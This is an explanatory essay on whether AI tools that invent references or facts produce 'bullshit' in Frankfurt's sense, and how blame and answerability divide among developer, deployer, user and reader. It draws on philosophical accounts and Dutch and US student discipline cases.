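# Who is the bullshitter when an AI tool produces misleading text, and how responsibility is assigned

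## Bullshit, the parties involved, and what it means to be responsible

In philosophy, bullshit means a statement produced without concern for whether it is true. This sense comes from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005), first published as an essay in 1986. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed requests with fluent text, philosophers have argued about whether the word fits what such AI tools produce. There is also debate about who has done the misleading when this kind of text misleads someone. Several people and companies contribute to the text, perhaps none of them meant to deceive anyone, and it is not obvious how to divide the blame, or the job of putting things right, among them.

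A student with an essay due in the morning asks ChatGPT for two thousand words on the causes of the First World War, with references. The text reads well and ends with a list of twelve books and articles, five of which do not exist. She hands it in under her own name without checking the list, and her teacher tries to find one of the invented articles. Who is the bullshitter? The student did not make up the references and did not know they were false. ChatGPT generated them, but it is a program, and it is doubtful whether a program can be unconcerned about truth in the way a person can. OpenAI trained the program, but nobody at the company has seen the essay.

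In the summer of 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for education disputes in the Netherlands, ruled on three such cases brought by students, according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. A marketing student in Groningen had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the bibliography of his finished thesis, and the result contained false entries. The court cleared him of fraud because an earlier version of the list was clean and his explanation was plausible. A student in Rotterdam, short of time, had let the tool compile her bibliographies, and she lost. Both had submitted references to works that do not exist, but the court cared about how much of the work each had left to the tool.

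### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt explains bullshit by comparing it with lying. A liar has a view about how things are and wants the listener to believe otherwise. To lie about the money in his pocket, for example, he has to know, or think he knows, how much is there, so that he can say something different. A bullshitter chooses or invents statements because they suit his purpose, and he cares whether they are true only so far as that affects his chances of getting away with them.

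One of the book's examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. He wants the crowd to think he is a patriot, and his statements about American history are only a means to that end. He is not lying, because he is not trying to make them believe anything he thinks is false. Frankfurt considers this indifference to truth a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar still responds to the facts, whereas someone who bullshits for long enough may lose the habit of paying attention to them.

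Bullshit can be true. The book compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy of the real thing but is still wrong because of how somebody made it. A student who picks a date at random and happens to get it right has still bullshitted. This makes bullshit hard to identify from the text alone. Two essays could match word for word, and one might be bullshit while the other was an honest mistake, because the difference lies in what their writers were doing.

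The Dutch court faced this difficulty in its third case. A law student in Maastricht denied using AI and blamed the errors in her references on a poor internet connection, her memory and incomplete notes. The judge checked the notes and could not find the errors in them. She lost the case. Erasmus Magazine reported that there was no conclusive proof, but that fraud was the best explanation.

Two ideas run through Frankfurt's book, and one can be present without the other. The first is a lack of concern for truth, which he calls the essence of bullshit. He develops it from a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a run-over dog. He answered with disgust that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that this reaction was absurdly intolerant, but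 it has a point. Pascal was not trying to describe her feelings accurately, which is different from trying and making a careless mistake.

The other idea is that the bullshitter deceives people about what he is doing. He passes himself off as someone trying to communicate the truth, and Frankfurt says this misrepresentation is his one indispensable feature. Pascal hardly fits this description, since it is a stretch to suppose that she was hiding from Wittgenstein how little she knew about dogs. In a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion or politics without concern for truth, but Frankfurt says this isn't bullshit because nobody pretends to have that concern.

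The choice between the two ideas matters a great deal once a machine is involved. A program can lack concern for truth without having any aims, as a doorbell does. The claim that a program misrepresents what it is trying to do is much stronger, because it seems to require that the program have aims.

### Soft and hard bullshit

Three philosophers, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, split the concept along this line in 2024, in a paper that argued for applying it to ChatGPT. Their definitions, which the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt sets out in *Output first*, a talk on bullshit and language models, come to this:

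- **Bullshit** in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- **Hard bullshit** is bullshit whose speaker also means to mislead the audience about what he or she is up to.
- **Soft bullshit** is bullshit whose speaker has no such intention.

Pascal's remark is soft bullshit. An essay is hard bullshit, even if every date in it is correct, when the student who wrote it has read nothing, does not care whether it is right and wants her teacher to think she has done the work. The examiners at the University of Groningen made roughly this accusation, arguing that the student listed fictitious sources to give the impression of having studied them. *CBE Z26002057 Fraude* (2026), a ruling by the university's appeals board that appears to concern the same marketing thesis, records their argument. The board upheld the finding of fraud in March, but the Council of State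 did not when it ruled a few months later. If the student's own story is right, he produced neither kind of bullshit, because he had consulted real literature and then botched the list, and Frankfurt's account separates careless mistakes from not trying.

The Rotterdam programme allowed students to use AI only if they filed a declaration with their prompts and the AI output they had used. A student who files one may still be indifferent to whether the text is true, but she isn't hiding how she produced it, so it would be difficult to accuse her of hard bullshit.

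Hicks and his co-authors conclude that language models produce at least soft bullshit, and also hard bullshit if they can be said to have the relevant intention. Critics reply that a program has no attitude to truth and that many of its answers are accurate and useful.

### The text, the act and the person

In ordinary conversation there is little need to distinguish between bullshit, bullshitting and the bullshitter, because the person who says the words also has whatever intention is behind them. The distinction matters for the student's essay, which may contain bullshit even though it is unclear whether anyone bullshitted in producing it.

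Wyatt takes from the philosopher Florian Cova the point that bullshit text and the act of bullshitting can each occur without the other. Somebody with no regard for truth may by luck write a sound paragraph, and somebody in good faith may write an empty one. Separating the two requires a test based on the quality of the text, regardless of its maker's attitude. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does nothing to further the aims of that inquiry. In his example, which is close to the student's, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and gets five that do not exist. On Frankfurt's account, by contrast, one would first have to ask what attitude lay behind the list.

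"Bullshitter" is an even looser word. Wyatt quotes Michael Wreen, who compared it in 2013 with "smoker". In the weakest sense, a smoker is anyone who smokes on a given occasion. In a stronger sense, a smoker is someone disposed to smoke, which one cigarette does not show. Likewise, a bullshitter can be someone who produces bullshit once or someone disposed to produce it. Wreen strengthens both senses by requiring that the person produce the bullshit deliberately.

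If handing in the essay counts as producing it, the student is a bullshitter in the weakest sense, and so is ChatGPT. Wyatt, who sets aside whether bullshit is deliberate, accepts this for language models but says it depends on the circumstances. If a developer trains a model only on medical articles and trains it to answer every question directly, the model is disposed to produce bullshit when asked for the birth year of Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved. It would not have that disposition if it were trained on a large body of early American history and trained to answer only when it has the information.

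Calling a model a bullshitter in one of the weaker senses describes its output but doesn't settle who is to blame. People who ask who the bullshitter is in the student's case usually want to know whom to attribute the act to.

### How a language model produces text

A language model, the core of a tool such as ChatGPT, is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through a network of billions of adjustable numbers. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually comes next. This lowers the average of −log p(next piece | preceding text), which does not measure whether the text is true. The trained model still reproduces many facts, because true statements are often more likely continuations than false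 ones.

To generate an answer, the tool draws one piece of text according to the probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how readily it draws less likely pieces. This procedure easily produces invented references, because a reference has a rigid form, with a surname, a year, a title and a journal, and the tool can fill each slot plausibly even when no such work exists. The industry usually calls false output that a model presents as fact "hallucination".

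A model with only this first training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds, and a large gap means the higher-scoring answer is almost certain to be preferred. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

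RLHF therefore rewards what people rate highly. Raters who check the facts will push the model towards accuracy, but those in a hurry may prefer a confident tone or a tidy list of sources, and those preferences go into the scores too.

Testing can add to the problem. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025, in a passage that Wyatt quotes, that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. For example, if a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns zero. If the test deducted more than a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, that guess would score worse on average than "I don't know".

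Developers also reward models for answers that a computer can check, for example in mathematics and programming, and connect AI tools to search engines so that a tool can look up a reference before listing it. These methods reduce invented sources but do not eliminate them. They also make it harder to say flatly that a model's output has no connection with the truth.

### Developer, deployer, user and reader

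People choose the scoring rule and decide how thoroughly to check a tool for invented references before releasing it. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and decides what the training rewards. The *deployer* is the organisation that offers an AI tool to others, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website, and it may have obtained the model from another company. The *user* is the person who asks the tool for text and may pass it on. The *reader* receives the text and may be misled by it.

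One party can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. The student is both a user and the first reader of her essay, and the list of references may have misled her before it misled her teacher. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds is both the user and the only reader.

There is no agreement on which of these parties is the bullshitter. The linguist Mark Liberman described chatbots as "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 post on the blog Language Log about the paper by Hicks and his co-authors, but he did not say whose proxy they were. One commenter pointed to the companies that sell the tools, adding that if they misrepresent their products they are liars, which is different from being bullshitters. Another thought that readers deceive themselves about what the program is doing. The user is another candidate, and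 perhaps the obvious one when they hand in a chatbot's essay under their own name.

A pupil at Hingham High School in Massachusetts pasted text from the writing tool Grammarly into a history project without saying so. The tool had also made up several sources. When the school disciplined him and his parents sued, he argued that AI is not an "author" whose work anyone can steal. *High School Can Discipline Student for Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the federal court was not persuaded. A pupil may not hand in *Beowulf* as his own work either, even though its origin is obscure. The school could hold the pupil responsible for what he submitted without identifying another author.

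### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it refers to a duty, as when a lawyer has a responsibility to a client. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets that use aside and also distinguishes moral responsibility from causal responsibility.

*Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring something about. The student, OpenAI, and the program all helped cause the false references in the student's essay, as did, in a small way, the people whose articles went into the training data. Saying so need not imply criticism. *Moral responsibility* means being an appropriate target of blame or praise, and most causes of an event are not appropriate targets of either.

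*Answerability* means being the party others can rightly ask to explain, correct and repair what went wrong. It often falls on people who are not to blame. For example, an editor who printed a false figure in good faith still owes readers a correction. (Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, to mean that someone can be called on to give their reasons.) *Liability* means being required by law to pay or submit to a penalty. The law sometimes requires this of a party who is not at fault, as when an employer has to pay for damage that an employee did at work.

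The Groningen case shows that a person can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. The student's request to ChatGPT was a cause of the false entries, and he answered for them by admitting the errors at once and sending in a corrected list. But the Council of State held that a mistake of this sort was not a matter for the examination board to punish, and that the lecturer could deal with it through a lower mark.

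Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which are each necessary and together sufficient according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). First, the person must have had enough control over the action. On one standard notion of control, explained in the encyclopedia's general entry, she must have been able to do otherwise. Second, what she knew at the time must make it proper to hold her accountable for the action and its consequences.

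Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to deserve blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists several possibilities. She may need to be aware that her act is wrong, all things considered. It may be enough that she believes the act has the features that make it wrong, or merely that she could have noticed them.

The student with the essay had control, since she could have checked the reference list or left it out, but she did not know that five of the references were false. If blame requires awareness, she may not be to blame for the false references, though she may still be to blame for passing off the essay as hers. If being able to find out is enough, she is to blame for them, because the check is quick. In the Groningen case, the judge himself tracked down three disputed sources "after a simple search", according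 to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026).

OpenAI is in nearly the opposite position. It can know from testing that its model will sometimes invent references, and it controls the training. But it knows nothing about this essay and could not have stopped her from handing it in. The teacher had no control over what the student wrote. It is unclear whether either condition can apply to ChatGPT.

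There may be cases in which no party meets both conditions, although the harm is of a kind for which someone should seemingly be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Whether misleading AI texts really leave such gaps is hard to say before looking at each of the parties. Anyone who has to judge the student's essay, or another text like it, faces a series of questions, which are easiest to take in this order:

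1. Is the text bullshit, or is it an honest error or a lie, and how could anyone tell?
2. Whose statement is it, and could the AI tool itself be the speaker?
3. Is the tool like a pencil, which nobody blames for what people write with it?
4. What does the user answer for?
5. What does the developer answer for?
6. When developers and deployers offer excuses, which of them hold?
7. What can advertising agencies and propagandists teach about responsibility that several people share?
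8. If several parties are responsible for one text, how should responsibility be divided among them?

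## How to tell whether a text is bullshit, an honest error or a lie

Suppose the student's teacher searches for all twelve references and finds that five do not exist. She still does not know whether those five result from a lie, an honest error or bullshit.

Philosophers test for bullshit in two ways. They can use a *process test*, as Frankfurt does, and look at how the text was produced, or use an *output test* and look at what is wrong with the text itself. The choice matters in practice for AI text because readers have the text in front of them but usually know little about how it was produced.

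### Testing the process

Hicks and his co-authors apply a process test to ChatGPT and try to do so without settling whether it has a mind. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its statements are true. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. True sentences are often convincing, so ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, but its aim would still be to convince. They conclude that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth in both cases, and is therefore at least a soft bullshitter.

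This means ChatGPT bullshits even when it is right. The three philosophers accept this, and point out that good human bullshit often contains some truth, which helps make it convincing. They write in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument in Scientific American, that nothing in the process that generates the text checks whether it is true.

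Both halves of the argument are open to question. If ChatGPT has no intentions, its indifference is only the absence of a concern for truth, which a rock lacks too. Hicks and his co-authors agree that it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters, but they reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like statements. The argument then seems to depend mostly on those sentences and rather little on the missing concern. If ChatGPT does have intentions, the argument depends on what its developers designed it to do. The claim that they aimed only at convincing text fits a model trained only to predict the next word better than one whose developer also rewards correct answers.

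Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right, but she wants a definition that does not mention attitudes. In what she calls "mindless bullshitting", a model responds to a fact-seeking prompt with content that could be true or false, without first assessing whether it is true. The restriction to fact-seeking prompts excludes fiction, since a user who asks for a story does not want reliable information. The assessment replaces the human speaker's concern for truth, and Fisher understands it as a procedure that can confirm or refute the content against available information before the user sees it. Her wording also avoids the question of whether a program can say or assert anything.

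Her main example is a question about John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when he fell in a pond, although she knew of no such incident. It produced a detailed account in which Major stepped too close to the edge during an event in the summer of 1992 and came out soaked, smiling in front of the photographers. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT answered that no such incident was documented and that she might be misremembering.

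It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had since started to check its answers, but she adds in a footnote that it apparently had not, because other users still got false accounts with the same or similar prompts. If nothing checked the November answer, it was mindless bullshit by her definition, even though it was correct and a careful tool would have produced the same answer. She could not tell from the answer whether it had been checked. Most readers of AI text can't tell either, and this is the main practical weakness of process tests.

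Fisher argues, more hopefully, that models need not bullshit, because developers can build in safeguards. Some safeguards check a draft before the user sees it, comparing it with existing sources and removing or flagging whatever looks doubtful. Others act before the tool drafts an answer. When the tool detects a fact-seeking prompt, it gives a warning, points to an authoritative source or passes the question to other software instead of generating an answer freely. Fisher's example is a plug-in that connected ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha, a system that computes answers from stored data. If a user asked for the distance between two cities, ChatGPT reformulated the question, Wolfram|Alpha calculated the distance from the coordinates, and ChatGPT included the result in its reply. When this works as intended, Fisher thinks, ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting.

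Fisher requires little of a safeguard. It need not guarantee that the output is true or even that the sources are good, since a person who repeats what she found in a poor source isn't bullshitting either. A false answer that got through a check can therefore be the machine counterpart of an honest error. Fisher also imagines a counterpart of lying, a model that assesses its outputs and releases only those it classifies as false. Hicks and his co-authors don't make these distinctions and count all of a chatbot's outputs, true or false, as bullshit.

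One difficulty with Fisher's definition is that people ask AI tools for many things besides facts. Her clearest cases are simple questions about matters of public record, but the Groningen student asked ChatGPT to reorganise a bibliography, not to answer a question, and it returned false entries. If "fact-seeking" covered any request where the user relies on the facts in the result, it would include nearly everything except fiction.

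### Testing the output

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan argued in 2025 that the discussion should start from the text. Wyatt, who builds on their paper, reports three reasons. First, developers train some models for correctness, and these appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Yet they still sometimes produce text that is false, exaggerated, illogical, shallow or falsely profound, and an output test can count such text as bullshit without any claim about indifference. Second, comparing a model with a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person. A human who does not care about the truth could have cared, but it is contentious whether a model could. Third, a good account should be selective, counting only some of what a model produces as bullshit.

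Wyatt illustrates selectivity with two cases. One is the list of five articles on theories of truth that ChatGPT made up. In the other, he asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude to judge his draft paper as a hard-headed referee for the philosophy journal *Mind* would. The report identifies significant flaws in his arguments that he had not noticed, and he uses it to improve the paper. It would be strange to call this report bullshit, but Hicks and his co-authors have to, because they hold that the model is indifferent to truth whatever it produces.

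Wyatt admits that these reasons are not decisive and that a more sophisticated process test might address some of them. Fisher's definition is arguably such a test, since it is selective and makes no claim about a model's attitudes. It is less clear what the definition implies about the referee report, because there is no public record of whether an argument has a gap, and it is hard to say what assessing such a report for truth would involve.

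Florian Cova, a philosopher in Geneva, offers the most developed output test. His *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) starts from a cartoon in which a man orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, but whoever wrote the menu was not indifferent to the truth, because the name had to correspond to the dish. CVs contain similar bullshit. For example, someone who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet writes that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory.

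A defender of Frankfurt could answer that the man with the CV cares about truth only because he doesn't want to be caught lying, which is how bullshitters care about it. Cova replies that this standard is too broad. A student who gives correct exam answers only to get a good grade would count as a bullshitter, and so would a scientist who tests his theory scrupulously because he wants a Nobel Prize and can't win one unless the theory is true.

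On Cova's own definition, a claim is bullshit if it meets two conditions:

- It appears at first sight to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or somebody presents it as making one.
- On closer inspection by a minimally competent inquirer, it would turn out to make a much less interesting contribution.

An interesting contribution gives a surprising or illuminating answer to a question that matters to the people asking it. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms, can spot obviously bad reasoning and knows what most people around her know, but she need not be a specialist. Closer inspection requires her at least to ask what the claim really means and then to look for easily accessible information on whether it is non-trivial and either true or based on reasonable evidence.

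The minimal standard is meant to keep honest errors from being classed as bullshit. Suppose a scientist proposes a bold but plausible hypothesis, and a colleague refutes it after years of work. The hypothesis was wrong, but it was not bullshit, because nobody could have found the error with a superficial check.

Cova also argues that process tests classify too much as bullshit. In Cova's example, a man called John believes whatever he sees in television documentaries and repeats it in conversation. If he hears in one programme that homeopathy can cure cancer and in another that it does not work, he repeats both claims with the same lack of effort. Cova thinks that only the claim about curing cancer is bullshit. Most people pass on most of what they know the way John does, so a process test that required careful inquiry would classify most of what anyone says as bullshit.

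Another argument comes from how people defend an author. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who first distinguished the two kinds of test, observed that to vindicate Hegel one would have to show that his writing makes sense, not that he cared about the truth.

The output test depends on the reader's competence, though. Cova quotes two sentences about thermodynamics from a psychological study, one scientifically valid and one meaningless, and admits he could not tell them apart. This seriously limits the test for AI text, which is fluent even in fields where the reader may not know the basics.

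Wyatt's definition simplifies Cova's. It counts an assertion offered to an inquiry as bullshit if the assertion furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This has the advantage of explaining what meaningless, trivial, vague, irrelevant, unsupported and invented assertions have in common, which is that they are more likely to be useless to the inquiry. But Wyatt leaves out Cova's minimally competent inquirer, and so the definition no longer protects honest mistakes from counting as bullshit. If a man misreads a timetable and tells his friend the wrong departure time, his assertion does nothing to help the friend catch the train. It is therefore bullshit by Wyatt's definition, though hardly anyone would call it that. Cova's definition may give the same result here, since anybody could look up the time.

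Lies cause a similar problem. Cova accepts that some lies are also bullshit if they purport to convey something important. A cheating husband who says he had lunch with Barack Obama produces both a lie and bullshit, while one who says he had lunch with Bob from the accounting department only lies. This seems reasonable, but an output test can establish only that a text is worthless. We have to look at how the text was produced to find out why somebody produced it.

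### Objections to the word

Some critics accept that chatbots produce a lot of bad text but do not think "bullshit" is the right word for it. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, argues that a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense pursues an ulterior motive without regard for truth, and that indifference to truth without such a motive is not bullshit. An actor rehearsing a script or someone singing a song is indifferent to whether the words are true, but is not bullshitting because they have no ulterior motive. Routledge argues that a chatbot has none either.

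The actor is a counterexample to the definition Hicks and his co-authors give if it covers every utterance. Wyatt suggests that they must have meant only assertions, and an actor does not assert his lines. The requirement of an ulterior motive is less convincing, because Fania Pascal, in Frankfurt's own example, wasn't obviously after anything. Routledge's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit.

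Routledge also argues that a model can track the truth indirectly. A compass follows only the Earth's magnetic field, but this helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later training, but he thinks it is misleading to call such a system indifferent to truth.

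Hicks and his co-authors would presumably reply that they have already allowed for a model that is right more often than chance. The disagreement is about what "indifferent" means. A model without a mind is indifferent, however accurate it is, if the word means lacking an attitude, and so is a compass, but a good model is not indifferent on most everyday subjects if the word means that the output does not vary with the facts. The second meaning is more useful to a reader deciding how far to rely on a text. A commenter on Routledge's article also remarked that a compass becomes more erratic near the pole. Similarly, a model is likely to be least reliable on obscure subjects, where it had little text to learn from.

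Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, likewise thinks that recent accounts conclude too quickly that language models are bullshitting. His guide to calling bullshit on them requires a person to understand the basic nature of the models, including how they function and what they produce, and to be able to recognise bullshit. It is easy to meet only one of these requirements. Someone who knows that a model predicts the next word, but has not thought much about bullshit, may dismiss a sound referee report that it wrote as bullshit. Someone who knows Frankfurt's work but not the technology may imagine that the model is bluffing as a person would.

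The most thorough rejection is Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry's *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), which treats "bullshitting" as a metaphor, along with "hallucinating" and "confabulating" (filling a gap in one's memory without meaning to deceive). A metaphor uses something familiar to explain something less familiar. It can fail because the two are not similar enough, their parts cannot be matched in a workable way, or the familiar thing is itself unclear.

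Pantsar and Fabry think the term "soft bullshit" doesn't fit ChatGPT because ChatGPT is too unlike a human speaker. Hicks and his co-authors describe ChatGPT as engaged in producing utterances, and their definition of soft bullshit mentions the speaker's agenda, but ChatGPT is not engaged in anything and has no agenda. For hard bullshit, Hicks and his co-authors suggest that people can treat ChatGPT as if it intended to deceive users about what it is. Pantsar and Fabry answer that describing a program as if it had an intention does not give it one. If the developers are the ones deceiving users, the subject has changed from the chatbot's mistakes to the developers' attitudes, and in 2024 Pantsar and Fabry saw no evidence that OpenAI had set out to deceive anyone in this way.

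The criticism of hard bullshit seems right to me­thodologically cautious readers, but the criticism of soft bullshit is weaker.

Something with no agenda has no intention to mislead people about it, so it can meet that part of the definition. Fisher's definition does not mention agendas, and an output test concerns only the text. Pantsar and Fabry have a practical worry that some people will take the metaphor literally and start to believe that chatbots have intentions, and this still applies to all of these uses. They prefer to speak of factual mistakes, which they think are bound to happen in a system that works by picking up general patterns.

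### Tools that search, check or decline to answer

The claim that a chatbot always bullshits is most plausible for a bare language model that generates an answer in one go. Many current tools also search the web, open the pages they cite, run calculations, or decline to answer.

In 2024, Hicks and his co-authors doubted that search and databases help much, because a model treats whatever a database returns as more text to build on and composes its queries by the same kind of prediction as everything else. They also pointed to tests from 2023 in which GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, often failed to put a problem into a form that Wolfram|Alpha could use. Tools have since become much better at such steps, and the failures showed only that a check can go wrong, as it can when a librarian looks something up. On Fisher's account, a tool that consults a source and misreads it has made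 something like an honest error.

However, a tool that searches may not check every sentence it writes. One answer may contain a figure from a page the tool has just opened, followed by an explanation it generated without a source. By Fisher's definition, the explanation could be bullshit even if the figure is not, so it makes little sense to judge the answer as a whole, let alone the tool.

Declining to answer is a different kind of safeguard because it leaves no content to assess. Wyatt's imaginary model, which answers only when it has information on the subject, would avoid a good deal of bullshit this way. But a denial such as "There was no such incident" is a factual claim, and a model can generate it with as little checking as went into the story about the pond.

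Text from a model trained for correctness is harder to classify. A developer who rewards a model for right answers checks its answers during training, but nobody checks the particular answer a user later gets, so by Fisher's definition that answer may still be mindless bullshit. By Routledge's comparison with the compass, the model still tracks the truth. Researchers have also proposed the Bullshit Index, which measures how far a model's statements depart from its internal estimate of what is true. This measure would make little sense if models had no such estimates.

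Machine-checked proofs are the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI-generated text is always bullshit. In 2026 mathematicians used AI models to prove new results in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Someone who releases only proofs that pass has assessed the content about as strictly as anyone can. Such a proof also passes the output tests, since it settles the question it was written to settle.

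Hicks and his co-authors could still say that the model does not care whether the proof is correct and that the checker is what ensures correctness. They may be right, but then "it always bullshits" means that the model lacks a certain attitude, and readers can't use it to decide which texts to rely on. Lean checks only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. If the model adds a paragraph in English about what the theorem means, Lean does not check that paragraph, which could be wrong or even bullshit.

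### Sorting a doubtful text

None of the tests is enough on its own, but someone who doubts a text can use them in sequence, starting with tests of the output because it is easier to inspect.

1. **Take one statement at a time.** Write down the question that the statement should answer. In the student's list, seven references were real, and a verdict on the whole list would be unfair to them.
2. **Ask what it means, then look it up.** These are Cova's two steps. If the statement turns out to be clear, true and useful, there is usually no reason to go on, unless the dispute is about how the person produced it.
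3. **If it fails, find out how it came about.** Drafts, notes and saved prompts help with the person's part. For the tool's part, see whether it searched for anything, and whether the page it cites contains the statement.
4. **Ask what the person believed and tried to do.** If she knew the statement was false and wanted readers to believe it, she lied. If she believed it and had made a real attempt to get it right, it was an honest error. If she would have used it either way, it was bullshit.
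5. **If the evidence runs out, describe only the text.** "False", "unsupported" and "invented" are all accurate descriptions that require no guess about anybody's state of mind.

Readers cannot always check a claim. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, distinguishes claims within a person's "epistemic reach", whose truth she could find out for herself with enough effort, from claims outside it. He imagines standing bored in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks and remarking, just to sound clever, that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion looks closely and sees that it does, so she learns something from bullshit because she could check it against the painting. Users can often check computer code and moral arguments in a similar way, by running the code or thinking the argument through.

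If a friend known to exaggerate his insomnia says he slept three hours last night, one can at least infer that he slept longer. Landes says that if the friend just picked a number, one can infer nothing. Inferring nothing is sound advice for an obscure reference from an AI tool, but it is too pessimistic when the tool has a good record on the kind of question at hand, because its answers are then some evidence even if nobody has checked them.

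Each test can also give a verdict that most people would reject. The table applies four of them to some ordinary cases.

| Case | Hicks and co-authors | Fisher | Cova | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model without search invents a reading list | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| A model gives a correct date without any check | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| A tool looks up a date in a faulty source and repeats it | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit if an easy search would expose it | Bullshit |
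| A model writes a referee report that improves a paper | Bullshit | Unclear | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| A person describes a dull job grandly but truthfully on a CV | Disputed | Does not apply | Bullshit | Bullshit if it does not help the employer |

The example of the correct date shows that process tests are a poor guide for a reader who only wants to know when something happened. Output tests are a poor guide for judging the person or tool behind the text because, as the example of the faulty source shows, they don't take into account a reasonable attempt to get the date right.

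The output tests all give the same result for the student's five invented references, and the teacher can apply them in a few minutes. The student is harder to judge. If she assumed that ChatGPT had looked the works up, she made a mistake, though perhaps a careless one. If she didn't know they were invented but would have kept them anyway as long as nobody would notice, she was bullshitting. If she found out before the deadline and handed in the list anyway, she was lying about her sources. The teacher can ask her and look at her saved prompts, but may still be unable to tell. In that case, the teacher can mark the essay down for citing five works that do not exist, without calling the student a liar or a bullshitter.

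## Whose statement it is, and whether the AI can be the speaker

When the teacher marks the essay down for its five invented references, she treats them as the student's statements, although the student composed none of them. Similarly, a president answers for a speech that an aide wrote, and we don't blame a newsreader for the news she reads. The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "Footing" (1979) divides the speaker into three roles. The *animator*, which Goffman also called the "talking machine", voices or displays the words. The *author* chooses the words. The *principal* is the person or organisation whose position the words state, and who is committed to them.

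In conversation one person usually fills all three roles. But when a press secretary reads out a president's statement, she is the animator, the aide who drafted it is the author, and the president is the principal. When people ask whose statement something is, they mostly want to know who the principal is. With AI tools, the principal is easy to identify in some settings and very hard to identify in others.

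A private chat is the hardest case. Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets a wrong answer. The program is the animator, and if choosing words does not require a mind, it is also the author. But there seems to be no principal. The user only asked a question, and nobody at OpenAI saw the reply or decided what it should contain. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, contrast such replies with a recorded "Please mind the gap", which somebody chose for the purpose. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make a similar contrast with a bank's form letter. Its writers have never met the customer, but they decided what she would read, whereas the engineers who build a chatbot decide neither the form nor the content of its replies.

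This matters because a person who tells you something normally owes *you* a defence of it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that commitments in speech hold between particular speakers, and concludes that chatbots create a new kind of responsibility gap. The user with the two medicines may have a complaint against OpenAI about its product, but it is doubtful that anyone at the company told her anything.

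The principal is easier to identify for a published article. A journalist who publishes an AI-drafted article under his own name is its principal, even if he didn't read it carefully, because publishing a text under one's name is a way of standing behind it. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) described AI-written papers of this sort as "nodded-through" by the human behind them.

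The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) objects to people publishing model-written text as their own. Readers learn whom to trust by keeping track of who was right about what, so they need the writer to stake some reputation on each assertion. They also want to be able to ask what he meant and how he knows. A journalist who has merely approved a model's draft can stake his reputation on it but will struggle to answer those questions. According to the post, such a text is not the testimony of the person who publishes it, even if it turns out to be the model's. That seems right if testimony means passing on something one knows. The journalist is still committed to the text, and the post also rejects the excuse that an error was only AI output.

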